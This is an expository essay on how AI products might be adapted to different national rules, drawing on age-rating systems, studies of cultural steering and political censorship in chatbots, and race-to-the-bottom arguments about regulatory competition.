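The best-developed precedent is the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC), run jointly by rating authorities from North America, Europe and other regions. A developer fills in one online questionnaire about a game, covering subjects such as blood, swearing and gambling. According to PEGI, the European rating body, the questionnaire combines the criteria of all the participating boards. The system then gives the game a separate rating for each region, so the same answers may produce "PG" in Australia and "12" in Europe. IARC says that app stores show users their local rating, and that the authorities later check some games and correct mistakes.

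Suppose a developer scores a pirate game's content on a scale from 0 to 3, giving it 2 for violence, 1 for gambling and 1 for swearing. Each of three countries multiplies these scores by its own weights and adds the results. A total below 5 means anyone may play, 5 to 9 means players must be at least 12, and 10 or more means only adults may play.

| Country | Weights (violence, gambling, swearing) | Calculation | Rating |
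|---|---|---|---|
| A, strict about violence | 3, 1, 1 | 6 + 1 + 1 = 8 | 12 and over |
| B, strict about gambling | 1, 8, 1 | 2 + 8 + 1 = 11 | Adults only |
| C, relaxed about all three | 1, 1, 1 | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 | Everyone |

The formula is invented, but the real tool also turns one set of facts into several national judgements, so A and B don't have to agree on whether gambling is worse than violence.

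The system has rated more than 19 million games and apps at no cost to developers, according to IARC's *The International Age Rating Coalition*. Australia tried it for a year from July 2015, and the Department of Communications and the Arts' *Evaluation of the IARC pilot* (2016) reports that it produced more than 496,000 ratings. The national Classification Board had made 514 decisions on computer games the year before. In random checks, the system's rating matched the Board's about 81% of the time.

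Most of the errors came from caution. The auditors found only three games whose developers had left out content that would have raised the rating, while far more developers exaggerated what their games contained. One declared blood and gore in a game called Whack a Mole, where the auditors found none. A detective game was refused classification by the tool, which amounts to a ban in Australia, and the Board then rated it PG.

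More recent checks, however, found more ratings that were too low than too high. According to the Classification Board, officials changed 83% of the IARC ratings they examined in 2024–25. Of those changes, 49% raised the rating, 8% lowered it, and 43% affected only the written advice to consumers. The 83% figure is a poor guide to the average game, because officials had picked out riskier ones, such as shooters and simulated gambling. Even so, regulators can't rely on developers to err on the side of caution.

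Unlike a game developer, who knows what is in the game, a chatbot developer can't list every answer in advance. The Australian evaluators found a smaller version of this problem with in-game advertisements, which could differ each time someone played and which the tool could not take into account. A shared questionnaire would therefore suit an AI product's fixed features, such as whether it infers emotions or lets guardians set time limits, but regulators would still have to test the answers the product gives users.

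### Blocking content by country

Websites can also show different content in different countries. In 2000 a French court ordered Yahoo to block access from France to Nazi memorabilia on its American auction site. Experts told the court that Yahoo could recognise about 70% of French users by their internet addresses, and around 90% if it also asked users for their nationality. Within two months of the final order, Yahoo banned most such items from its auctions worldwide, including for American users. Companies have since become better at locating users, and large social networks now routinely hide a post in one country and leave it visible elsewhere.

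Blocking often catches too much. When Russia tried to block the messaging service Telegram in April 2018, it also cut off millions of internet addresses belonging to Amazon and Google. Unrelated services failed because they shared those addresses, while many Russians went on using Telegram. AI filters can make the same kind of mistake. A filter that blocks every prompt containing "4 June" would stop questions about the Tiananmen Square killings, but also requests for help with an invitation to a birthday party on that date.

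### Four ways to vary an AI product

A developer can adapt a model to a market at different depths:

- Instructions: the developer adds a hidden text that states which country's rules apply. This is cheap and quick to change, but the model may not follow it reliably.
- Filters: separate software blocks certain questions or replaces certain answers. The model itself stays the same.
- Further training: the developer trains a copy of the model on examples of the answers it wants. Rozado (2024), in *The political preferences of LLMs*, moved models to chosen positions on the political spectrum with only modest amounts of such data.
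- Separate models: the developer trains a different model for each market. This gives the most control and costs the most.

Instructions and filters work only where the developer controls the service. If the developer releases the model's weights, anyone can run the model without those instructions and filters. Restrictions that come from training are part of the weights, so every copy includes them.

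### How well models follow national instructions

Most research on steering models measures how closely their answers match opinion surveys. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (Eren, Michalak and colleagues, 2026) gave five openly available models ten survey questions about subjects such as happiness, trust and national pride. It placed the answers on a two-dimensional map of national values and measured how far each model was from the people of each country. Without further instructions, all five models gave broadly Western answers.

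The researchers then told each model that it was a citizen of a particular country, such as Jordan. This reduced the average distance for every model, from 2.22 to 0.97 for Llama 3.3 but only from 3.09 to 2.01 for Gemma 3. They also used software to search for better instructions. The most successful method reduced Llama 4's distance from 2.01 to 0.82 but left Llama 3.3's at 1.35, higher than the 0.97 it had reached with the simple sentence. A developer therefore can't assume that instructions that work for one model will work for another.

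Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reached a more pessimistic result in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They asked five models, including GPT-4o and the French Mistral Large, to answer 180 questions as people from 15 countries would. On average, the gap between the models' answers and human answers was 6.1 times the gap between countries. Optimised instructions reduced this to 1.9 times. People in another country would therefore have been a better guide to Japanese opinion than a model told to answer as a Japanese person.

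The two studies are compatible because Eren and colleagues combined ten answers into one position on a map, where errors on single questions could cancel out, while Khan and colleagues compared the answers question by question. Regulators who read individual answers would see something closer to what Khan and colleagues found, although that study used models from 2024 and newer ones may do better.

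The language of the prompt also affects how well this works. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) found that instructions to answer as an American or a Chinese person brought answers 18.7% closer to survey results in English but only 4.9% closer in Simplified Chinese. A developer that tested its Chinese version in English could badly overestimate how well it worked.

Changing one of a model's values can change others. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) shifted the values of three open models by adjusting their internal activity, without retraining them. Moving a model along one axis, such as from traditional to secular values, also moved it along another. Human values are correlated in a similar way, so this may make the model more lifelike, but it is awkward for a developer that wants to change only the model's answers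 on religion.

None of these studies shows whether a model would comply with a value rule. A model could match Chinese survey answers perfectly and still fail China's refusal test, because the test is based on what officials forbid rather than on what the average citizen thinks.

### Restrictions that leak into other markets

National versions keep each country's values separate only if a restriction made for one market stays there. Evidence from Chinese models suggests that it often doesn't. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, each in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and the five American models at most 3%. Models refused less often in English, but language mattered much less than the model's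 country of origin. The gap between Chinese and American models shrank on less sensitive questions, so weaker technology alone can't explain it.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked newer models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. The requests were in English and differed only in the place names and the word for the government. Four Chinese-developed models refused 86% of the requests about China and 24% of the same requests about foreign democracies. Kimi offered a plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city but pointed the user to official channels when the city was Chinese. Four American models were also more cautious about China, refusing 23% of the requests about it and 0% of those about foreign democracies. Neither study proves that regulation caused the refusals, but both show that writing in English does not give the user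 an unrestricted version.

In September 2025 CAISI, the US Commerce Department's centre for AI standards and testing, also compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* puts the rate for DeepSeek's V3.1 model at 12% for answers in Chinese and 5% for answers in English. CAISI was hardly neutral, since it published the results alongside a statement by the commerce secretary that American AI "dominates", but the independent studies also found stronger political restrictions in Chinese models.

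Leakage varies a good deal between models and languages. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model with openly released weights, it agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. But *Controlling information in the age of AI* tested three Chinese chatbots on around 30 topics and found that their answers in English, French and Japanese were almost identical to those in Mandarin. The results may differ because CAISI counted agreement with talking points, while the chatbot test also covered refusals.

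Varying a model's answers by language is also a poor way to vary them by country, because many languages are spoken in more than one country. CEPA, an American think tank, describes an audit in which DeepSeek answered questions about the war in Ukraine largely accurately in English and Ukrainian, but endorsed Kremlin talking points in several of its Russian answers. People in Latvia who ask in Russian would presumably get those answers too.

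A model's restrictions do not always carry over when another company builds on it. The American company CTGT trained a new model on the answers of DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared the two on 152 pairs of questions. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that the censorship did not carry over to the new model. For instance, the DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the new model answered that there was. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and CTGT sells customised models to businesses that worry about inheriting censorship.

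Tests of American and European models have found slants and refusals too, but of a different kind. For *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in six languages. How favourably a model portrayed people varied with its region of origin and with the language, and American models differed among themselves on progressive values. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that the consumer version of Google's Gemini often refused because of safety filters. France's Mistral was among the models that most often wrote refusals themselves, rather than through a filter, though some of those refusals only meant that the model did not recognise the person. These studies don't establish whether a restriction adopted for, say, German law also affects users in Brazil, which would be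 the closest equivalent to the Chinese case.

### Who pays for national versions

Small companies, already at a disadvantage when national rules differ, may not be able to afford many versions. A developer that updates five versions monthly has 60 releases a year to check. The age-rating system suggests a partial solution. Its shared questionnaire is free, whereas Australian officials feared that sending every online game through the Classification Board would drive some small operators out of the market. Companies that host AI models could similarly offer ready-made settings for each country, though someone would still have to test those settings with each developer's product.

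Another objection is that the local version imposes values on people who never chose them. A Canadian tourist in Shanghai would get the Chinese version, and so would a Chinese dissident. Defenders can reply that visitors also obey local laws on alcohol and gambling. That is a reasonable answer for the tourist, who will soon go home, but a weak one for the dissident. A better reply is that the alternative may be no chatbot at all, and even a restricted one can explain a medical diagnosis.

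This reply is more convincing if the chatbot discloses what it is withholding. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese-developed models dodged political requests without openly refusing in 23% of their answers in Chinese but only 2% in English. If a notice said that local law prevents an answer, users would at least know to look elsewhere. But a government that wants people to forget a subject may forbid the notice too.

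National versions also make companies enforce censorship. Pan and Xu describe how China makes technology companies monitor content themselves and can fine or close those that fail. This gives them a reason to restrict more than the law requires. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the Chinese-developed models refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. When asked to classify such criticism, three of those models labelled it harmless to public order 95% of the time, meaning only that it mobilised nobody. The experiment can't establish whether fear of penalties, training data or general safety training caused the extra refusals.

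Companies can answer that they follow local law in every other business. They can also limit the damage by restricting only what the law clearly covers and publishing how often they do so. But a company that does this still helps a government keep information from its citizens. If it finds that unacceptable, it can leave, as Google did in 2010 when it stopped censoring its search results in mainland China and lost most of its business there.

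### Where separate versions are worth the trouble

Added duties and different thresholds rarely justify a separate version, because one product can usually satisfy every country. A separate version may still make sense when a duty, such as an identity check before every conversation, is expensive or annoying to users elsewhere.

National versions are most useful when one government requires what another forbids and neither will change its rules, because common standards and recognition can't resolve that conflict. The study-help chatbot's Chinese version could refuse a question about June 1989 while the version for an American agency answered it, as long as the developer checked that neither version's behavior had leaked into the other.

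This solution depends on each government regulating only its own market. If China also punished the company for what the American version said about 1989, the company would have to give up one of the two markets. The solution is also harder to apply when a developer releases a model's weights openly, because the developer can't control which version people use. A government could still regulate companies that offer the model to the public, but it would have little control over someone who runs it on a home computer.

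## Race to the bottom: when it happens and what prevents it

The more easily AI products cross borders, the more a government may fear that strict rules at home will send business abroad. If every government reacts by loosening its rules, the result is a race to the bottom. *Exporting regulatory standards*, a study of environmental and consumer rules, outlines the usual argument. Spelled out, it has four premises:

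1. Companies move to countries with loose rules, or companies already there win sales because their costs are lower.
2. Governments notice the lost business.
3. Each government loosens its rules to win the business back.
4. All of them end up with less protection than they wanted.

### How well the premises hold

United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026), an essay by the university's rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, warns that developers who find safety audits too burdensome may move their work to countries with looser rules. Marwala gives no example of a developer that has done so. Such a move is plausible because a developer can rent a data centre abroad for a training run. But developers can't take their customers with them, and they also need chips, electricity and engineers, which countries with looser rules don't necessarily have.

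Governments do notice lost business, but they may misjudge the cause. In its May 2026 resolution on AI and trade, the European Parliament complains that the EU received only 6% of global investment in AI start-ups between January and June 2024. The AI Act was not yet in force, so compliance costs can't explain the figure, although the prospect of the Act may have deterred some investors. The resolution also mentions shortages of computing power, energy, capital and skills.

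A government may keep its rules even when it blames them for lost business. In a 1997 essay reprinted in *Community and Autonomy*, the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf argues that competition has the least effect on highly political rules against activities that a country considers harmful in themselves, such as drug dealing, gambling or prostitution. The government expects to lose some business and accepts the loss. Many value rules are of this kind. China, for instance, let Google's search engine leave in 2010 rather than give up censorship. But Scharpf adds that moral rules have an economic cost, and that countries differ in how much of it they will accept.

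The fourth premise separates a race from an ordinary change of mind, since a government that repeals a useless rule loses nothing. *Balancing Positive and Negative Integration* (Scharpf 1997) describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by loosening its rules whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. Scharpf's historical example is child labour in the United States in the early twentieth century. Competition kept states from banning it, because a state that did so alone would have put its own factories at a disadvantage.

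### Rules on products and rules on production

Scharpf distinguishes rules on products from rules on how companies make them. A country that bans small parts in toys can apply the ban to every toy sold there, wherever it was made. Looser rules abroad give foreign manufacturers no advantage in that market, so the country has little reason to loosen its own. A rule on wages or pollution in toy factories binds only the country's own factories. If foreign toys are cheaper because their makers pay less, domestic manufacturers will ask for relief.

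A strict product rule can even help exporters. Buyers often can't judge quality, so they may trust a product more if a demanding regulator has checked it. Other governments then have a reason to raise their standards. Rules about how a product is made rarely have this effect, because the buyer gets the same product either way. Scharpf notes exceptions, such as American shoppers who looked for a trade union's label in their clothes.

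AI training rules can work like product rules or production rules. Suppose a country requires representative training data so that hiring software treats applicants fairly. This works like a product rule in that the country can test the finished software and keep out foreign products that fail. A minimum wage for data labellers, which hardly affects the model's answers, is a production rule and more exposed to competition. The same is true of limits on the electricity a training run may use.

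Copyright is a harder case. The AI Act requires anyone who provides a general-purpose model in the EU to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and its recitals say this applies wherever the training took place. The EU has thus made a rule about production a condition of sale. This removes much of the advantage of training abroad. But regulators can't easily tell from a model's answers which books it was trained on, so they depend on the provider's documents. Foreign governments may also object to European rules about what happens in their data centres.

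A country's product rule works only if the country can keep out products that break it. Countries that accept products made under foreign rules, as EU members have had to do for many goods since *Cassis de Dijon*, give up some of this power. A country also has trouble keeping out an AI model that anyone can download and run at home.

### What a common floor changes

Suppose a strict rule costs an AI developer 10 per user and a loose rule costs 4. Countries A and B both have the strict rule, and A considers loosening its own. The table shows what each country's developer would then pay to serve a user in B.

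| Arrangement | A's developer | B's developer | Advantage for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer's country sets the rule | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Each country accepts the other's rules | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Each accepts the other's rules above a common floor that costs 8 | 8 | 10 | 2 |

Whether A loosens also depends on how much it values the rule. Suppose each government values the strict rule at 3, the floor at 2 and the loose rule at 0. Suppose also that a country with a cost advantage of 1 gains 1 and the other country loses 1.

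If each country accepts the other's rules without a floor, A can raise its total from 3 to 6 by loosening, while B falls from 3 to −3. B then loosens too, and both end at 0, which is worse for both than staying at 3. With the floor, A can gain only 1 by loosening, from 3 to 4, and if B follows, both end at 2. Each country still has a reason to loosen, but the gain is smaller and so is the loss if both do it. A government may decide that a gain of 1 isn't worth an argument with its voters. If the buyer's country sets the rule, A would lose protection worth 3 by loosening and gain nothing.

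The calculation leaves out the pressure a company can put on product rules by refusing to sell. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because regulation there was too unpredictable. A government whose citizens want such a product may loosen its rule even though no foreign competitor has an advantage.

### The California and Brussels effects

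Strict rules can also spread. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect, after the state's limits on car exhaust. Scharpf explains that 1970 federal legislation allowed California to set stricter limits than the rest of the country and to keep out cars that exceeded them. California was too large a market to abandon, and building cars to several standards was expensive, so carmakers had a reason to lobby for uniform national limits, even if these were stricter than they wanted. Vogel contrasted this with the Delaware effect, named after the state that attracted companies by offering the least demanding incorporation rules.

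Scharpf doubts that the California effect is a race to the top, because California had no large car industry that could profit from strict limits and drivers gained little from buying cleaner cars. The effect depended on California's legal right to exclude dirty cars, which has proved vulnerable. In June 2025 President Trump signed resolutions withdrawing federal permission for several of California's vehicle rules, including its plan to phase out sales of new petrol cars, and California sued.

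The law professor Anu Bradford describes a similar "Brussels effect", in which EU rules spread because companies apply them worldwide or other governments copy them. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) calls the EU's data protection law the clearest example. The paper reports that Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft adopted EU privacy policy to keep their access to Europe, and that the law influenced regulation in at least 120 countries.

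One condition of Bradford's argument is that companies find it hard or expensive to make a separate European product. Critics doubt that this holds for much of AI. Alex Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, predicted in 2022 that the AI Act would influence AI in traded goods and on international platforms, but would have little effect on software built for one local customer. A developer can also switch off emotion inference for European schools and leave it on elsewhere. The Brussels effect should be stronger for rules about training, because retraining a large model for one market costs much more than changing a setting.

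The broader evidence gives little support to a general race to the bottom. Holzinger and Sommerer (2011) examined the environmental policies of 24 countries from 1970 to 2005 and found a clear race to the top. Holzinger and Knill (2004) suggest that international cooperation may explain why the predicted downward pressure doesn't appear. If so, this evidence is a weaker guide to how governments would regulate AI, where such cooperation is mostly missing. According to Vogel, environmental rules also add little to the cost of many products, so companies have less reason to escape them.

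Corporate taxes look much more like a race to the bottom. The average rate across the countries that the OECD tracks fell from about 28% in 2000 to 21% in the early 2020s. A government wants to keep the companies whose profits it taxes, but it doesn't mind losing casinos if it has banned gambling. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum rate of 15% for large multinationals, but a common minimum can give way when a powerful country objects. In January 2026 the countries agreed to exempt American groups from the main provisions.

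### What has happened to AI rules since 2025

Evidence of a race to the bottom would have to show that a government loosened AI rules it would otherwise have kept, because rules elsewhere were looser. Recent events in Europe and the United States meet this test only in part.

The EU's postponement of its rules for high-risk AI is the most obvious candidate for a race to the bottom. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The amendment also eased requirements for some categories of business. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, notes that the amendment's supporters spoke of "protecting Europe's competitiveness", which suggests they had foreign rivals in mind.

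But the missing technical standards are also a good explanation for the delay. The Commission originally proposed to start the high-risk duties once the standards and other support were ready, and no later than the current dates. Legislators chose fixed dates instead. A government that only wanted looser rules would be unlikely to have offered to start the duties earlier, or to have added two new bans. Raposo, who thinks the act overregulates, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reports that industry finds the EU's wider deregulation too slow while digital-rights groups think it goes too far. Competition probably contributed to the delay, but there is no good evidence that the EU ended up with weaker rules than it wanted.

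American trade pressure can make a strict rule expensive even if no company moves and no competitor has lower costs. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he thought discriminated against American technology companies. In November his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium to changes in the EU's digital rules. Such pressure can also work quickly, as it did in June 2025, when Canada dropped its digital services tax two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

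It is harder to show that the threats changed the AI Act. Lutnick spoke five days after the Commission proposed the delay, though American complaints had begun much earlier. In one resolution, the European Parliament warns both that outside interference could dilute the EU's standards and that premature or excessive regulation could harm innovation and investment. Both concerns may have influenced the votes for the delay.

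In the United States, the federal government has tried to override state AI laws. The House of Representatives approved a ten-year moratorium on such laws in May 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws he considered onerous. His reasons included competition with foreign rivals, so fear of losing an international race played a part. But the pressure on states to give up their rules came from the federal government, not from states undercutting one another.

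Colorado comes closer to a textbook race to the bottom. When Governor Jared Polis signed the state's law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, he worried publicly about its effect on Colorado's technology industry. In August 2025 the state postponed the law from February to June 2026. The law applies to companies that do business in Colorado, so a developer could not escape it just by moving to Texas, but fear of losing companies can weaken a rule even then.

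### When countries disagree about which way is down

A race to the bottom is easy to recognise when everyone agrees which outcomes are worse, as with more lead in drinking water. People often lack such agreement about value rules. Supporters of Colorado's law see it as protection against discrimination, but President Trump said in his December order that it may even force AI models to give false results to avoid treating groups differently. If Colorado repealed the law, its supporters would see a race to the bottom, while Trump would see more truthful AI.

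The same is true of political content. If China let chatbots discuss June 1989 to attract foreign developers, Chinese officials might complain of a race to the bottom, but most Europeans and Americans would welcome the change. Counting every looser content rule as lost protection would therefore be misleading.

Competition for large markets can also produce more control over content. In 2011 the film studio MGM digitally turned the Chinese invaders in its remake of *Red Dawn* into North Koreans to avoid offending China. It changed the film for every audience, so American viewers also got the version that was safer for the Chinese market. This is the California effect, in which a large market's strict rules spread beyond its borders, but it spread censorship instead of clean-air standards. A chatbot developer that wants a single version could likewise apply one country's restrictions to all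 its users. If it agreed to refuse questions about that country's leaders, other governments could ask for equal treatment.

When national versions are cheap to make, this risk is lower because the developer can keep each country's restrictions, such as censorship, in that country's market, provided they don't leak. But strict rules that most people would welcome, such as a ban on manipulating children, are also less likely to spread, because the developer can confine them in the same way.

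Scharpf found a similar limit in European social policy. All countries would presumably like cleaner air if they could afford it, so rich and poor countries can bargain over how much to require. But two governments that want different systems of labour relations may each prefer no agreement to the other's system. A common minimum standard is therefore realistic only for the parts of AI regulation where countries want the same thing.

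### Common floors

A common floor lets governments keep stricter rules, but to get everyone to agree, they may have to set it no higher than the least willing country will accept. For pollution, Scharpf proposed two floors, a high one for rich countries and a lower one for poor countries. Scharpf reasoned that rich countries compete mostly with each other, so each group needs protection mainly against undercutting among its own members. This would work less well for chatbots, because a developer in a poor country can sell to users in a rich one as soon as the service is online.

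The country where the work takes place can also set a floor. In the 1990s, European construction companies could send workers to Germany and pay them Portuguese or British wages. A 1996 directive let the host country require these companies to pay at least its own minimum wage. Scharpf describes this as suspending part of the effect of free trade in services. An AI agreement could similarly let foreign developers follow their home rules on documentation while the user's country sets minimum standards for what the system may do to users.

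Any floor also has to be enforced. If meeting the floor costs 8 but inspections are so rare that a country's developers spend only 5, their advantage over strict rivals who spend 10 is 5 rather than the agreed 2.

### Clauses against lowering protection and suspension of recognition

Some trade agreements forbid governments from weakening labour or environmental protections in order to attract trade or investment. Such a clause needs no common standard, because it compares each country's rules with its own earlier ones. It therefore suits countries with different values better than a shared minimum standard does.

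Breaches of a clause against lowering protection are hard to prove. The United States complained under a Central American trade agreement that Guatemala did not enforce its labour laws. In 2017 the arbitrators found that Guatemala had failed to enforce them at several companies, but ruled against the United States because it had not proved a sustained pattern of failures that affected trade. An AI case would be even harder to prove. If a country accused the EU of weakening the AI Act to help European companies, the EU could cite the missing standards as its reason. The clause would also have to specify which values it covers, or a government could breach it by relaxing censorship.

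A country that accepts foreign rules can protect itself by suspending recognition when its partner loosens them. In the numerical example, this reduces A's advantage in B's market from 6 to 0. A has little reason to loosen its rules if it knows that B will react within weeks, but if B needs three years of legal proceedings, A's developers may have won most of the market by then. The power to suspend quickly is also easy to abuse, as Swiss manufacturers of medical devices learned when the EU let recognition lapse in a dispute about something else. An agreement could reduce this danger by limiting suspension to the rule that changed and requiring evidence that protection has fallen.

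### Peer review

Governments can also review one another's policy changes before a race to the bottom starts. In 1997 EU countries agreed to report every year on their employment policies and to let the other governments comment and make recommendations. Scharpf thought this could discourage countries from cutting social protection in response to one another. France, for example, had reduced employers' social contributions, while Germany and Sweden had cut sick pay. If countries kept responding to one another's cuts, they could all end up with less protection and no better competitive position. Scharpf conceded that the reviews might be only symbolic.

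Reviews have more influence when a bad result harms the country under review. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, evaluates countries and publishes lists of those with weak controls. Trager and colleagues report that the share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. They acknowledge that it is hard to measure whether money laundering has fallen as a result. An AI review would have the same problem if it counted laws and agencies without testing how AI systems behave.

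### Certifying countries and restricting trade

Trager and colleagues want to attach trade consequences to such reviews. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies, for having and enforcing minimum standards. The scheme would work as follows:

1. Governments and experts agree on minimum standards, at first mainly for advanced models that could endanger public safety.
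2. The organisation checks whether each country has adopted the standards and can enforce them. It can monitor companies on behalf of countries that lack the staff.
3. Certified countries refuse imports whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They can also withhold advanced chips and other inputs.
4. To stay certified, a country may have to write these trade restrictions into its own law.

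The last step addresses a common weakness of international agreements: each government would rather let others bear the burden of punishing a violator. Under the proposal, a country that failed to apply the restrictions would risk losing its own certificate. The proposal's example is aviation, where the United States can bar another country's airlines if that country's authorities fall short of international safety standards. Worldwide civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 despite an enormous increase in passengers, though better aircraft surely deserve much of the credit.

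The threat works only if enough of a developer's customers are in certified countries. Suppose a developer charges each of its 100 users 25, of which it keeps 15 under the strict rule and 21 under the loose one. Under the strict rule it keeps 1,500 in total. If its government loosens the rule and it loses 40 users in certified countries, it keeps 60 × 21 = 1,260, which is less than before. If it loses only 20, it keeps 80 × 21 = 1,680, which is more. It breaks even if it loses about 29. A group of small countries could hardly impose the scheme on a developer with a large home market, but the EU and the United States together might.

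Trager and colleagues recognise that if one important market leaves, others could follow. They expect well-designed restrictions to pass the WTO's necessity test, especially if they follow agreed international standards. Restrictions on a dangerous model seem more likely to pass than restrictions on ordinary goods with AI somewhere in their supply chain. A car seat designed with an uncertified model may be identical to one designed without it, and the importing country would have to explain what danger it was keeping out.

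The scheme is also a poor fit for contested values. Inspectors can check whether a country makes developers secure their models against theft. But if they had to certify that a country's chatbots were truthful about history, China and the United States would each want to write the test. Countries would then face trade restrictions for having different values, and the countries with the largest markets would decide which values counted.

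### What a floor for AI could contain

The most developed attempt at a legal floor is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, separate from the EU, and it invites non-members to join its treaties. The convention commits governments to principles such as human dignity, equality, privacy, transparency and accountability. They must assess risks, give people ways to challenge harmful uses of AI, and consider banning uses they find incompatible with human rights. They may protect people more strictly than the convention requires.

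In late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, but not China. Only the EU had ratified, on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, according to *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia article. The EU does not count towards those three because it is not a member state. The convention was therefore not yet in force, and signing it does not by itself oblige a government to carry it out.

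Even in force, the convention would set a minimum standard of uncertain strictness. It requires governments to address the risks from private companies but lets them choose how. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to companies directly. The EU will do so through the AI Act, and Ukraine promises "other appropriate measures". If Europe's measures cost developers 10 per user and another party's cost 5, both might claim to comply, and the convention would leave most of the competitive advantage of cheaper rules in place.

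A floor that included China would have to be narrower and more specific. One way to choose its rules is to include only those that none of the governments would want to loosen. None would openly defend AI that makes sexual images of children or helps terrorists build weapons. A channel for complaints is another good candidate, since China requires one from chatbot providers and American agencies ask their vendors for one. A requirement to tell users they are talking to a machine would probably qualify too.

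Discrimination is harder. The three governments could all prohibit software that rejects applicants because of their race, but they would not agree on whether unequal interview rates are themselves evidence of discrimination. A floor could include the prohibition and leave the statistical test to each country. It would have to exclude political content altogether. If the agreed items accounted for 7 of the strict rule's cost of 10, a country that dropped every other requirement could gain an advantage of at most 3.
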